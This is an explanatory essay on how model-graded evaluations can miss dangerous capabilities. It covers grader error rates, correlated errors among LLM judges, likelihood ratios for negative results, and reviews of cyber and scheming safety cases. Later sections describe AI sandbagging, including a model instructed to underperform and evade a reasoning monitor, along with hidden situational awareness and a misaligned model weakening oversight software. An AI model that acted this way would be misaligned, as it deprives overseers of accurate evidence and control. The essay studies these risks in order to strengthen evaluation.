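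These judges and subjects date from 2024 or earlier, and newer graders will do better on the same tests. But the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the subject, so it holds for any generation of models. Halving the number of expert labels is worthwhile, but a laboratory that would need 1,000 to measure a subject precisely will still need at least 500 if its grader is no better than the subject.

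### The UK institute's framework for checking graders

The correction methods above use a single pair of error rates or one average difference. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible approach developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators fit one statistical model to all the marks and estimate the grader's errors and the subject's performance together, instead of validating the grader first and testing the subject later. The institute's post *LLM judges on trial* gives dangerous-capability testing as one reason to care about reliable grading, with help for cyberattacks and self-replication as examples.

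The framework treats each mark as the result of several influences added together. For a score from 1 to 10, the simplest useful version is:

underlying score = average + grader effect + subject effect

The underlying score is continuous, and estimated cut-off points convert it to a mark from 1 to 10. The cut-offs are estimated because the step from 5 to 6 on a rubric may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. The method is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values. If the whole range for the grader effect is below zero, the evaluators have good evidence that the grader marks more harshly than the experts.

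Evaluators can then add terms for other possible biases. The table lists the ones that matter most when a low score supports a safety claim.

| Question for the tester | Term in the statistical model | Consequence for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grader mark lower than experts? | Grader | The score is too low overall |
| Does it mark some subjects differently? | Grader combined with subject | Its error rates may not carry over from an older subject |
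| Does it disagree with experts more on some tasks? | Grader combined with task | One correction for the whole test is wrong |
| Does it prefer longer answers? | Length of answer | Short correct answers may lose marks |

A tester using the framework would report each of these effects and its range, along with how strict each grader is and how closely the graders agree. Agreement figures alone can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, the standard measure of agreement was below zero, which suggests strong disagreement. The measure was substantially higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness or leniency, so most of the disagreement was a constant difference that evaluators could correct. If the disagreement had been concentrated on a few tasks, a constant correction would have hidden it.

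The task term is the most likely to reveal a grader that fails on hard tasks. To estimate it, people have to mark several answers to each hard task. In the paper's example, two models answered each of four questions 25 times, and a person and an automatic grader marked every answer.

All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover biases the researchers built in, but not how large those biases are in real dangerous-capability tests. The framework also compares automatic graders with human scores, which it treats as a form of ground truth.

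### When the subject is better than the experts

All these methods assume that the labelled answers resemble the rest in the ways that affect grading, and that the experts' labels are right. The first assumption often has to hold for many unlabelled items. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity was 0.97. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged that this assumes the same error rates for every pair.

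A more capable subject can break that assumption even if the grader and the tasks stay the same. For example, a grader might accept 85% of correct answers on 100 ordinary tasks but only 30% on 100 hard ones. An older subject solves 60 of the ordinary tasks and none of the hard ones, so the evaluators measure a sensitivity of 0.85. Its successor solves 80 ordinary tasks and 60 hard ones. The grader accepts 68 of the successor's correct answers on ordinary tasks and 18 on hard ones, so its sensitivity for the successor is only 0.61. If it has the same specificity as the legal grader, it reports a pass rate of 44%. Correcting that rate with the older subject's error rates gives about 50%, but the successor's true rate is 70%.

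Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the grader's error rates separately for groups of answers it may treat differently, such as short and long ones, and combining the results. Grouping by difficulty would fix the problem in the example above, provided the evaluators had enough correct answers to hard tasks. If only the tested model can solve those tasks, the correct answers have to come from its own output, and experts have to find them there.

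A subject model more capable than the experts also undermines the second assumption. Suppose it gives 200 answers, 100 of them correct. The experts accept 60 of the correct answers and reject the other 40 because the method is unfamiliar. The grader accepts 55 of the 60 that the experts accepted and 5 of the 40 that they rejected. Neither the experts nor the grader accepts any of the 100 wrong answers.

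The grader accepted 55 of the 60 answers the experts called correct, so its sensitivity appears to be 92%, but it is really 60%. The five correct answers that it accepted and the experts rejected count as its mistakes. Both correction methods give a pass rate of 30%, the same as the experts' own, when the true rate is 50%. More expert labels would narrow the interval around 30% without moving it closer to 50%.

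If several experts mark each answer but all learned the same methods, they may wrongly reject the same unfamiliar ones, and comparing their marks won't expose the error. Experts may also decline to judge the hardest answers. If the evaluators then drop those answers, as researchers sometimes do with unclear cases, the labelled set will contain mostly answers that are easy for people to judge, and the grader's sensitivity will look higher than it is.

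Evaluators do not have to rely on experts to recognize a successful answer when success can be checked another way, such as by a program that confirms an exploit. For the remaining answers, they can report the corrected rate for a range of plausible sensitivities, along with the sensitivity at which the argument that the model lacks the capability would fail.

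## Errors that models share

Evaluators who doubt one grader's verdict can ask several models and follow the majority. They can also use different models to write the test, elicit the tested model's capabilities and grade the results, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. Both plans work only if the models make different mistakes. Shared errors are mistakes that two or more models make on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict. They can leave nine verdicts with no more information than two independent ones. They can also make the tested model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on which models share the error.

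### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together on only one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls were comparing the outputs of two programs.

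*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

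Of the programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs on which two or more failed together. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs. The students had made the same subtle mistakes. For example, four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but causes errors at a computer's limited precision. Every common fault that the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities.

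Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and that voting might still help, though by less than independence predicts. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce the common faults. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

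*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to five AI agent systems running 23 models, which wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screen. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

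Voting helped the agents. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while voting groups of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group only 419. But at the 95th percentile, the failure count fell only from 429 to 419, because a vote can't remove a mistake that two of the three voters make. Ron and colleagues traced many of the common failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A panel of graders has a similar weakness because all of them read the same rubric.

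### Measuring the overlap

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about shared errors. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

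Observed agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree in this sense on 82% of items.

Suppose two models each grade 100 answers and get 80 right. They are both right on 70, both wrong on 10, and split on the other 20. Their observed agreement is 0.80 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.68, so k = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, 1 means the models always succeed and fail together, and a negative value means one tends to be right where the other is wrong. When two models are equally accurate, k equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

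Goel and colleagues set out to fix two weaknesses in error consistency. If the right answer to a question is A and two models answer B and C, the formula counts that as agreement because both are wrong. The formula also ignores confidence. A model that gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51% is almost identical to one that gives them 51% and 49%, but their top answers differ.

Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the outer formula and redefines both kinds of agreement. For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. It is the sum over the options of p₁ × p₂, averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement uses the average probability that each model puts on the correct option, p̄₁ and p̄₂, and assumes that each spreads the rest evenly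 over the wrong ones:

expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1 / (number of options − 1))

On a question with ten options, two independent models that are both wrong will pick the same wrong answer only one time in nine, so CAPA treats matching wrong answers as strong evidence of similarity.

The first weakness disappears for two graders that only pass or fail each answer, because if both are wrong they must have given the same verdict. CAPA is more useful for checking whether a grader and a subject would give the same wrong answer to a task. Both measures need items with known correct answers, so evaluators have to assume that the similarity they measure on those items carries over to items without them.

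### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band. They excluded pairs from the same developer so that models trained on another's output would not distort the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests.

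*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion from a larger analysis. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company matched more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match about 13 points more often than an average pair.

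Models with unrelated names can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on nearly every Helm question that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

All these questions were multiple choice, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to grading, picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. For five small open models, which were right about two-thirds of the time, the average correlation was 0.20.

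### Nine graders worth two

A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into a number of votes. People in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so a survey of 100 neighbours contains less information than a survey of 100 strangers. For n graders whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent votes is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

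Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers. On RewardBench, a test in which the grader picks the better of two responses, the average correlation was about 0.44. That makes 1 + 8r about 4.5, so the nine graders were worth about two votes. On a language task, where the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the nine were worth 2.18 votes.

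Adding graders soon stops helping because the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between graders. At a correlation of 0.44, a thousand graders would provide fewer than 2.3 effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on three language tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. It also compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread among human annotators, and by that measure the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

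Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those (9.1%) the answer was wrong. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong answer. CAPA distinguishes these two kinds of shared error, while error consistency does not. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Having the models reason in writing first raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy.

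Some items are hard for everyone, which could explain part of the overlap. Kohli allowed for this by simulating independent models that found the same items hard, and difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any of the three language tasks. A bigger reservation is that the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a model that disagrees with them on an ambiguous item may not be wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

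Evaluators who ignore the correlation between graders will be too sure of their results. If ten graders mark 100 answers, they produce 1,000 verdicts, but the evidence about the model being tested still comes from only 100 answers. Hossain and colleagues used samples of 100 items to compare a statistical test that counted every vote as a separate observation with one that counted each item once. In up to 28% of the samples, only the first test found a significant difference between two systems.

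### Whether mixing companies helps

A common remedy is to choose graders from different developers. Several studies have measured how much this reduces the correlation between the graders' errors, and their results disagree. The last column of the table applies the 1/r limit, where r is the correlation between errors of graders from different companies. It gives the maximum number of independent votes that any number of graders with that correlation could be worth. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) studied models solving reasoning problems, and *SynthAVE* (2026) studied models checking labels for online shopping data.

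| Study | Correlation within a company's models | Correlation between companies | Most votes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Kohli (language task) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues (frontier models) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 2.4 |

The largest benefit, in *SynthAVE*, may partly reflect how the researchers built the panel. Its 21 graders were combinations of models and prompts, and the same model with two prompts will repeat most of its mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* found a correlation of 0.68 when it sampled one model repeatedly, so replacing a second copy of a model with a different model helps more than switching companies. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Whichever study is right about companies,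 every correlation between companies in the table is too high for a panel of any size to match three independent votes.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that an auditor from a different family would share fewer errors with the model it checked, but found no reduction. The mistakes of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Pairing a model that tended not to give a verdict with a more decisive one did help. The experiment had only two different graders, and its best combination got no more verdicts right than a small model working alone.

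Whether models share errors seems to depend more on differences in capability than on which companies made them. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved on their own. The small models' mistakes differ partly because small models make many more mistakes. Li and colleagues made a smaller change, replacing at most two members of a panel of the most accurate models with less accurate ones. This raised their measure of diversity by 25–56% and slightly improved accuracy, because the models they removed had mostly duplicated one another.

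Using a different kind of software as a grader may not avoid shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

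### Errors that a grader shares with the subject

When a grader and a subject have learned the same falsehood, the grader accepts the subject's wrong answer as correct, a false positive. Goel and colleagues measured this effect with nine graders, 39 subjects and 8,707 questions. Each subject answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each subject was to each grader, and the graders marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

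The correlation between similarity and the grader's scores averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate subjects resemble accurate graders, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every grader after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

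Two other studies found errors in the same direction. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), graders choosing between two responses favoured those from their own model family in all four families tested. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses panels whose members all miss the same corrupted factual claim. When a panel's decision to accept a claim is risky, it has the claim checked against evidence. That safeguard suits someone worried about false claims, but evaluators arguing that a model lacks a capability need to check the rejections.

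When a grader has less knowledge than the model being tested, it can make the opposite error and mark correct answers wrong because it doesn't recognise them. This error comes from a difference between the two models, so making them more alike would reduce it. Kim and colleagues found both errors when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Every grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

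An example with round numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a grader gets 70 of 100 questions right and uses its own answers as the key. Suppose also that when the grader and a subject are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm. A weaker subject gets 50 questions right, all of them among the grader's 70. A stronger one gets 90 right, including all of the grader's 70.

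| Subject | True score | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50 | 50 | 18 of the 30 both got wrong | 68 |
| Stronger | 90 | 70 | 6 of the 10 both got wrong | 76 |

The true gap of 40 points shrinks to 8. If the danger threshold were 80, the evaluators would wrongly conclude that the stronger subject fell below it. If that subject had given the same wrong answer as the grader on all ten questions they both got wrong, its reported score would have been 80, reaching the threshold. A real grader can do better than this one because it may recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced.

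When the grader resembles the subject, the similarity tends to raise the subject's score, which makes it harder to support a claim that the subject lacks a dangerous capability. Similarity therefore does not always make such claims too optimistic. An evaluator who replaces a related grader with an equally able but unrelated one may see the score fall, and should not take the fall as evidence that the subject is safer than it seemed.

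### Errors that the testers share with one another

Similarity among the models that do the testing is more dangerous. Suppose that in the image-program test, an attacker could also extract the secret through the part of the program that reads captions. The designer misses that route and writes no task for it. The elicitor gives the subject tools suited only to the faulty width check. If the subject attacks the caption reader anyway and reports its approach, the grader may mark the report as a misunderstanding of the flaw. Together, the three models would produce a false negative, and none of their records would show a mistake.

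If the model being tested has the same blind spot as the model that designed the test, the test correctly measures what the tested model would do alone. But a person who knows about caption readers could tell the model to use one, and the model might then complete the task. The result would therefore apply to an AI system acting by itself but not to misuse by an expert.

None of these studies measured how often a designer, an elicitor and a grader all miss the same route to harm. The closest evidence is the experiment by Ron and colleagues, in which agents built by different companies misread the same geometric condition in the same way. Several models seem at least as likely to all miss a route to harm that rarely appears in public text.

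Several graders can also reject the same correct answer, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. For example, three graders might each reject 30% of correct protocols and 90% of faulty ones, and all reject a protocol that was initially as likely to be correct as faulty. If their errors are independent, they would all reject a correct protocol 2.7% of the time and a faulty one 72.9% of the time, so the probability that this one is correct falls to about 4%. If they always give the same verdict, the second and third graders add no information, and the probability is 25%.

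Automated graders seem to share a tendency to mark too low. Rao and Callison-Burch used seven test sets that involve rating work on a scale, and on six of them Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than people did. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written rubric left out. Even then, the result would be no less worrying for an inability argument, because a dangerous-capability rubric can leave things out too.

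The average correlation between graders' errors may not reveal shared errors that make a panel unreliable. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most graders share from errors concentrated in a smaller group. When errors are concentrated in a smaller group, the average correlation across the panel can fall while its majority decisions become less reliable. In a panel grading biology, that group might be the models whose safety training makes them wary of hazardous material. Evaluators would need to compare the graders' errors on hazardous items separately from their errors on other items.

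### Three checks with a common cause

Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers analyse such common causes of failure separately, because multiplying the parts' failure rates does not account for them.

Suppose evaluators look for a dangerous ability using a test written by one model, a scaffold search run by a second and a transcript review by a third. Each check misses the ability 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

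Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a method of attack that none of the models has encountered. The common cause defeats all three checks 10% of the time. In the remaining 90% of cases, each check misses for reasons of its own one time in nine, which keeps its total miss rate at 20%. The probability that all three miss is:

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

The checks now fail together about 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Each check's miss rate is still 20%, so nobody looking at one check alone would notice a change.

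The correlation between the misses of any two of these checks is 0.44, the same as for Kohli's graders on RewardBench. It is therefore plausible to assume that half of models' misses have a common cause, though other patterns of error could produce the same correlation. Nine such checks would be equivalent to about two independent votes, but the chance that all nine miss would still be 10%, not the 4% (0.2²) expected from two independent checks. This is because the effective number of votes describes how precise an average is and doesn't predict how often every check will fail at once.

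By the same calculation, ten independent checks would all miss about once in ten million cases, but ten checks with this common cause would still all miss 10% of the time. Halving the misses peculiar to each check would leave the joint rate at about 10.0%, while halving the common cause would cut it to about 5%. Better prompts for each model mostly reduce the misses peculiar to each check. Reducing the common cause requires a check that can succeed where the models fail together, and the small differences that Brilliant and colleagues considered would probably not be enough.

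Evaluators can measure the joint miss rate directly by hiding known abilities in models and running every check on each one. About 30 planted abilities would be enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 0.8%. The checks together would have only a 4% chance of catching all 30 if the joint rate were 10% (0.9³⁰), but a 79% chance if it were 0.8%. The result also depends on which abilities are planted, and a set written by another model would probably leave out the attacks that models tend to overlook.

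## How much a model-graded negative result should count in a safety case

Evaluators who know how often their tests miss a capability can work out how much weight a negative result deserves. Developers usually report only that the model scored below a threshold and leave readers to judge how reassuring that is. Two negative results that look the same in a system card can deserve very different weight, depending on how likely each test was to detect a dangerous capability if the model had one.

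### What a negative result does to the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. For a negative test result, where the claim is that the subject has the dangerous capability:

likelihood ratio = P(negative result if capable) / P(negative result if not capable)

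The likelihood ratio for a negative result is one minus the detection rate, divided by one minus the false alarm rate. The detection rate is the probability that the whole test (tasks, elicitation, software and grading together) would reveal a capability the model has. A reader can multiply their earlier odds that the model has the capability by this ratio to get the odds after a negative result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules the capability out.

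Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability (odds of about 0.43) that the subject has the capability, and the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a negative result | Probability of the capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 27% |

The false alarm rate hardly affects these figures. With a detection rate of 50%, a reader who starts at 30% ends at 18% if the test never raises a false alarm and at 21% if it raises one time in five. The reader's starting estimate matters much more. Someone who started at 60%, perhaps because the previous model had come close to the threshold, would still be at 44% after the same negative result. To bring a reader from 30% down to 1%, a test needs a detection rate of about 98%.

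A test's detection rate can differ greatly from its grader's sensitivity. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a danger threshold of 50, and the subject has a 60% chance of solving each task. Assume for simplicity that the grader never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts 95% of correct answers, the subject will score 50 or more about 94% of the time. If it accepts 85%, that falls to about 62%, and if it accepts 70%, to about 6%. After a negative result, the reader who began with a 30% probability that the subject is dangerous would end at about 3%, 15% and 30% respectively. The least sensitive of these graders still marks 82% of all answers correctly, yet its negative result is almost no evidence of safety. Correcting the score for the grader's error rates would fix this, as long as those rates hold for the subject's answers.

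A second negative result helps only if the second test can catch what the first one missed. Suppose a reader puts the probability that the model has the dangerous capability at 18% after the first negative result, and a second test with a 50% detection rate is also negative. If the two tests miss independently, the probability falls to about 11%. If the second test misses 90% of what the first one missed, the probability stays at about 18%.

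### Where detection rates could come from

The most direct way to estimate how often a test detects an ability that is present would be to plant known abilities in models and count how many the test finds. If it found all of 30 planted abilities, that would support a detection rate of around 90%, at least for abilities like those.

Developers could also retest the last ten models they ruled below a threshold, using today's scaffolds and graders, and count how many results change. This would underestimate how often negative results are wrong, because today's methods also miss some capabilities, but retesting old models would take little work compared with building new tests.

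Published detection rates are rare, and most concern searches for hidden behaviour. Anthropic's automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted oddities. If a search with that detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate found nothing, a 30% suspicion of hidden behaviour would fall to about 12%. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases. With the same false-alarm rate, a clean report from that monitor would lower a 30% suspicion of hidden sandbagging only to about 29%.

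One reason for the shortage is that the science of measuring AI risk is young. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists precise, repeatable measurement of AI risk as an open research area and says that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Until measurement improves, a reader has to estimate the detection rate from how the evaluators built the test, which means going through the safety argument claim by claim.

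### A cyber safety case, claim by claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks in which broad claims rest on narrower ones, down to claims specific enough for a test score to support. It also lists "defeaters", or ways a claim might fail.

The template's top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release, since evaluators can't test for attacks they haven't foreseen. Testing supports the part of the argument about conventional attacks. For these, the developer describes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer asks whether the AI system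 could raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers test the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system unable to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string, then serve as proxies for discovering and exploiting flaws. Goemans and colleagues wrote before developers had handed much of this work to models. The table's middle column marks where a model could now do it, judging by practices developers have since described.

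| Claim | Work a model could now do | Doubts the template lists |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the right risk models | Draft the attackers, methods and targets | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| The tasks and thresholds match real attacks | Write tasks and estimate their difficulty | Developers have an incentive to choose tasks the system fails; combined scores may not capture the full range of real ability |
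| The system scored below the threshold | Grade partial progress and written reports; read transcripts | None, but the template suggests independent review |
| Evaluators drew out the system's full ability | Search for prompts and scaffolds; decide which failures are spurious | Others may conceal better techniques; states may have better training examples |
| The system did not underperform on purpose | Look for signs in transcripts; supply examples for fine-tuning | A sudden jump in ability could let a model resist fine-tuning; poor examples may not bring out its skill |

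The template lists no doubts about the claim that a model grader would support most directly. That made sense for capture-the-flag challenges, where a program compares two strings. A developer who used the same structure for biology would have to add a claim that the grader accepts successful answers, and the template has no obvious place for it. The template assumes without evidence that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only ways to miss an ability, but a grader that rejects successful answers would produce the same low score.

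Using a model for elicitation can weaken the evidence for two claims in a safety case, that elicitation was thorough and that the system was not sandbagging. In the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, evaluators keep refining prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. A weak elicitor can reach that point early, because it runs out of ideas or mistakes a spurious failure for a real one. The template also uses fine-tuning on good examples as evidence for both claims. If a weaker model writes the examples, as in the password-locking experiments with Llama 7B, that evidence is weaker for both.

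One of the template's assumptions is out of date. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the leading models could sandbag strategically, and they thought sandbagging mattered less for misuse than for other risks. Since OpenAI's experiment with Astra, a developer can no longer cite the general weakness of current models as evidence against strategic sandbagging.

Goemans and colleagues also acknowledged that their argument treats each claim as fully true once evidence supports it. They suggested that future versions assign probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument. For a single risk model tested in one way, about ten claims have to hold. If a reader were 95% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, the probability that all ten hold would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If any claim failed, the argument would no longer show that the system was safe,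 although it could still be safe.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside reviewers

A published safety case from Google DeepMind illustrates these weaknesses with real results. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it) to cause severe harm. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

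*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review and had little contact with DeepMind.

Much of the testing needed no judge. In the situational awareness tests, the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer, and success meant a visible action, such as changing a configuration file, repairing a tool or reading a log. In one of the stealth tests, the model had to evade an automatic classifier. People provided the baselines, which were few and noisy by DeepMind's own account. The main weaknesses the reviewers found therefore had little to do with grading.

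The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests. If each test would detect the capability half the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, 11 independent negative results would lower a 30% probability that the model has the capability to below 0.1%, while three would lower it to about 6%. The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests, covering one's tracks and evading the classifier, gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. Two others gave weak evidence against it.

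Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence by how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false, the idea behind the likelihood ratio. They chose not to publish numbers because, they wrote, the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and applied to real use. Instead they used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The results gave moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in deployment. The two reviewers who did this work found the process useful for examining the evidence but did not find its outputs directly useful.

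That reluctance is a fair objection to the arithmetic above, because assigning a detection rate of 50% can make a guess look like a measurement. But a verbal grade also depends on a judgment about how often the tests would have caught the capability, and readers can't see or challenge that judgment. Giving a range of detection rates, with a reason for each end, would show how much of the conclusion depends on guesswork.

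The reviewers then built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion. The one about testing begins with sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might sandbag, but according to Barrett and colleagues it applied no technique to rule this out. Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to do so: show that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitor it for the intention to sandbag, or prevent it from sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning on good examples. They rule out the first when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging would require. The Gemini tests measured such abilities, so a model that knew it was being tested might have hidden its awareness and received a reassuringly low score.

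This also weakens an attractive feature of DeepMind's argument, which is that it fails only if the model has both stealth and awareness. If a reader put the probability of each ability at 18% and the doubts were independent, the probability of both would be about 3%. But sandbagging could hide both abilities at once. If a common cause like this accounted for all the doubt, the probability of both would be 18%.

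Another counter-case concerns DeepMind's assumption that people would supervise Gemini at least as closely as they supervise employees. The reviewers answered that AI systems work faster, produce more than people can check, and may eventually write the monitors and evaluation code used to oversee them. A misaligned model could then weaken safety software in a way that helps its successor. The reviewers rate this scenario's plausibility as low to moderate, but rising, and report no instance of it.

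The last counter-case is that test scores alone can't justify a deployment decision, however good the tests are. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation controls changes, trains staff and responds to incidents. Barrett and colleagues say engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Testing alone can't do this, because it would take about three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion.

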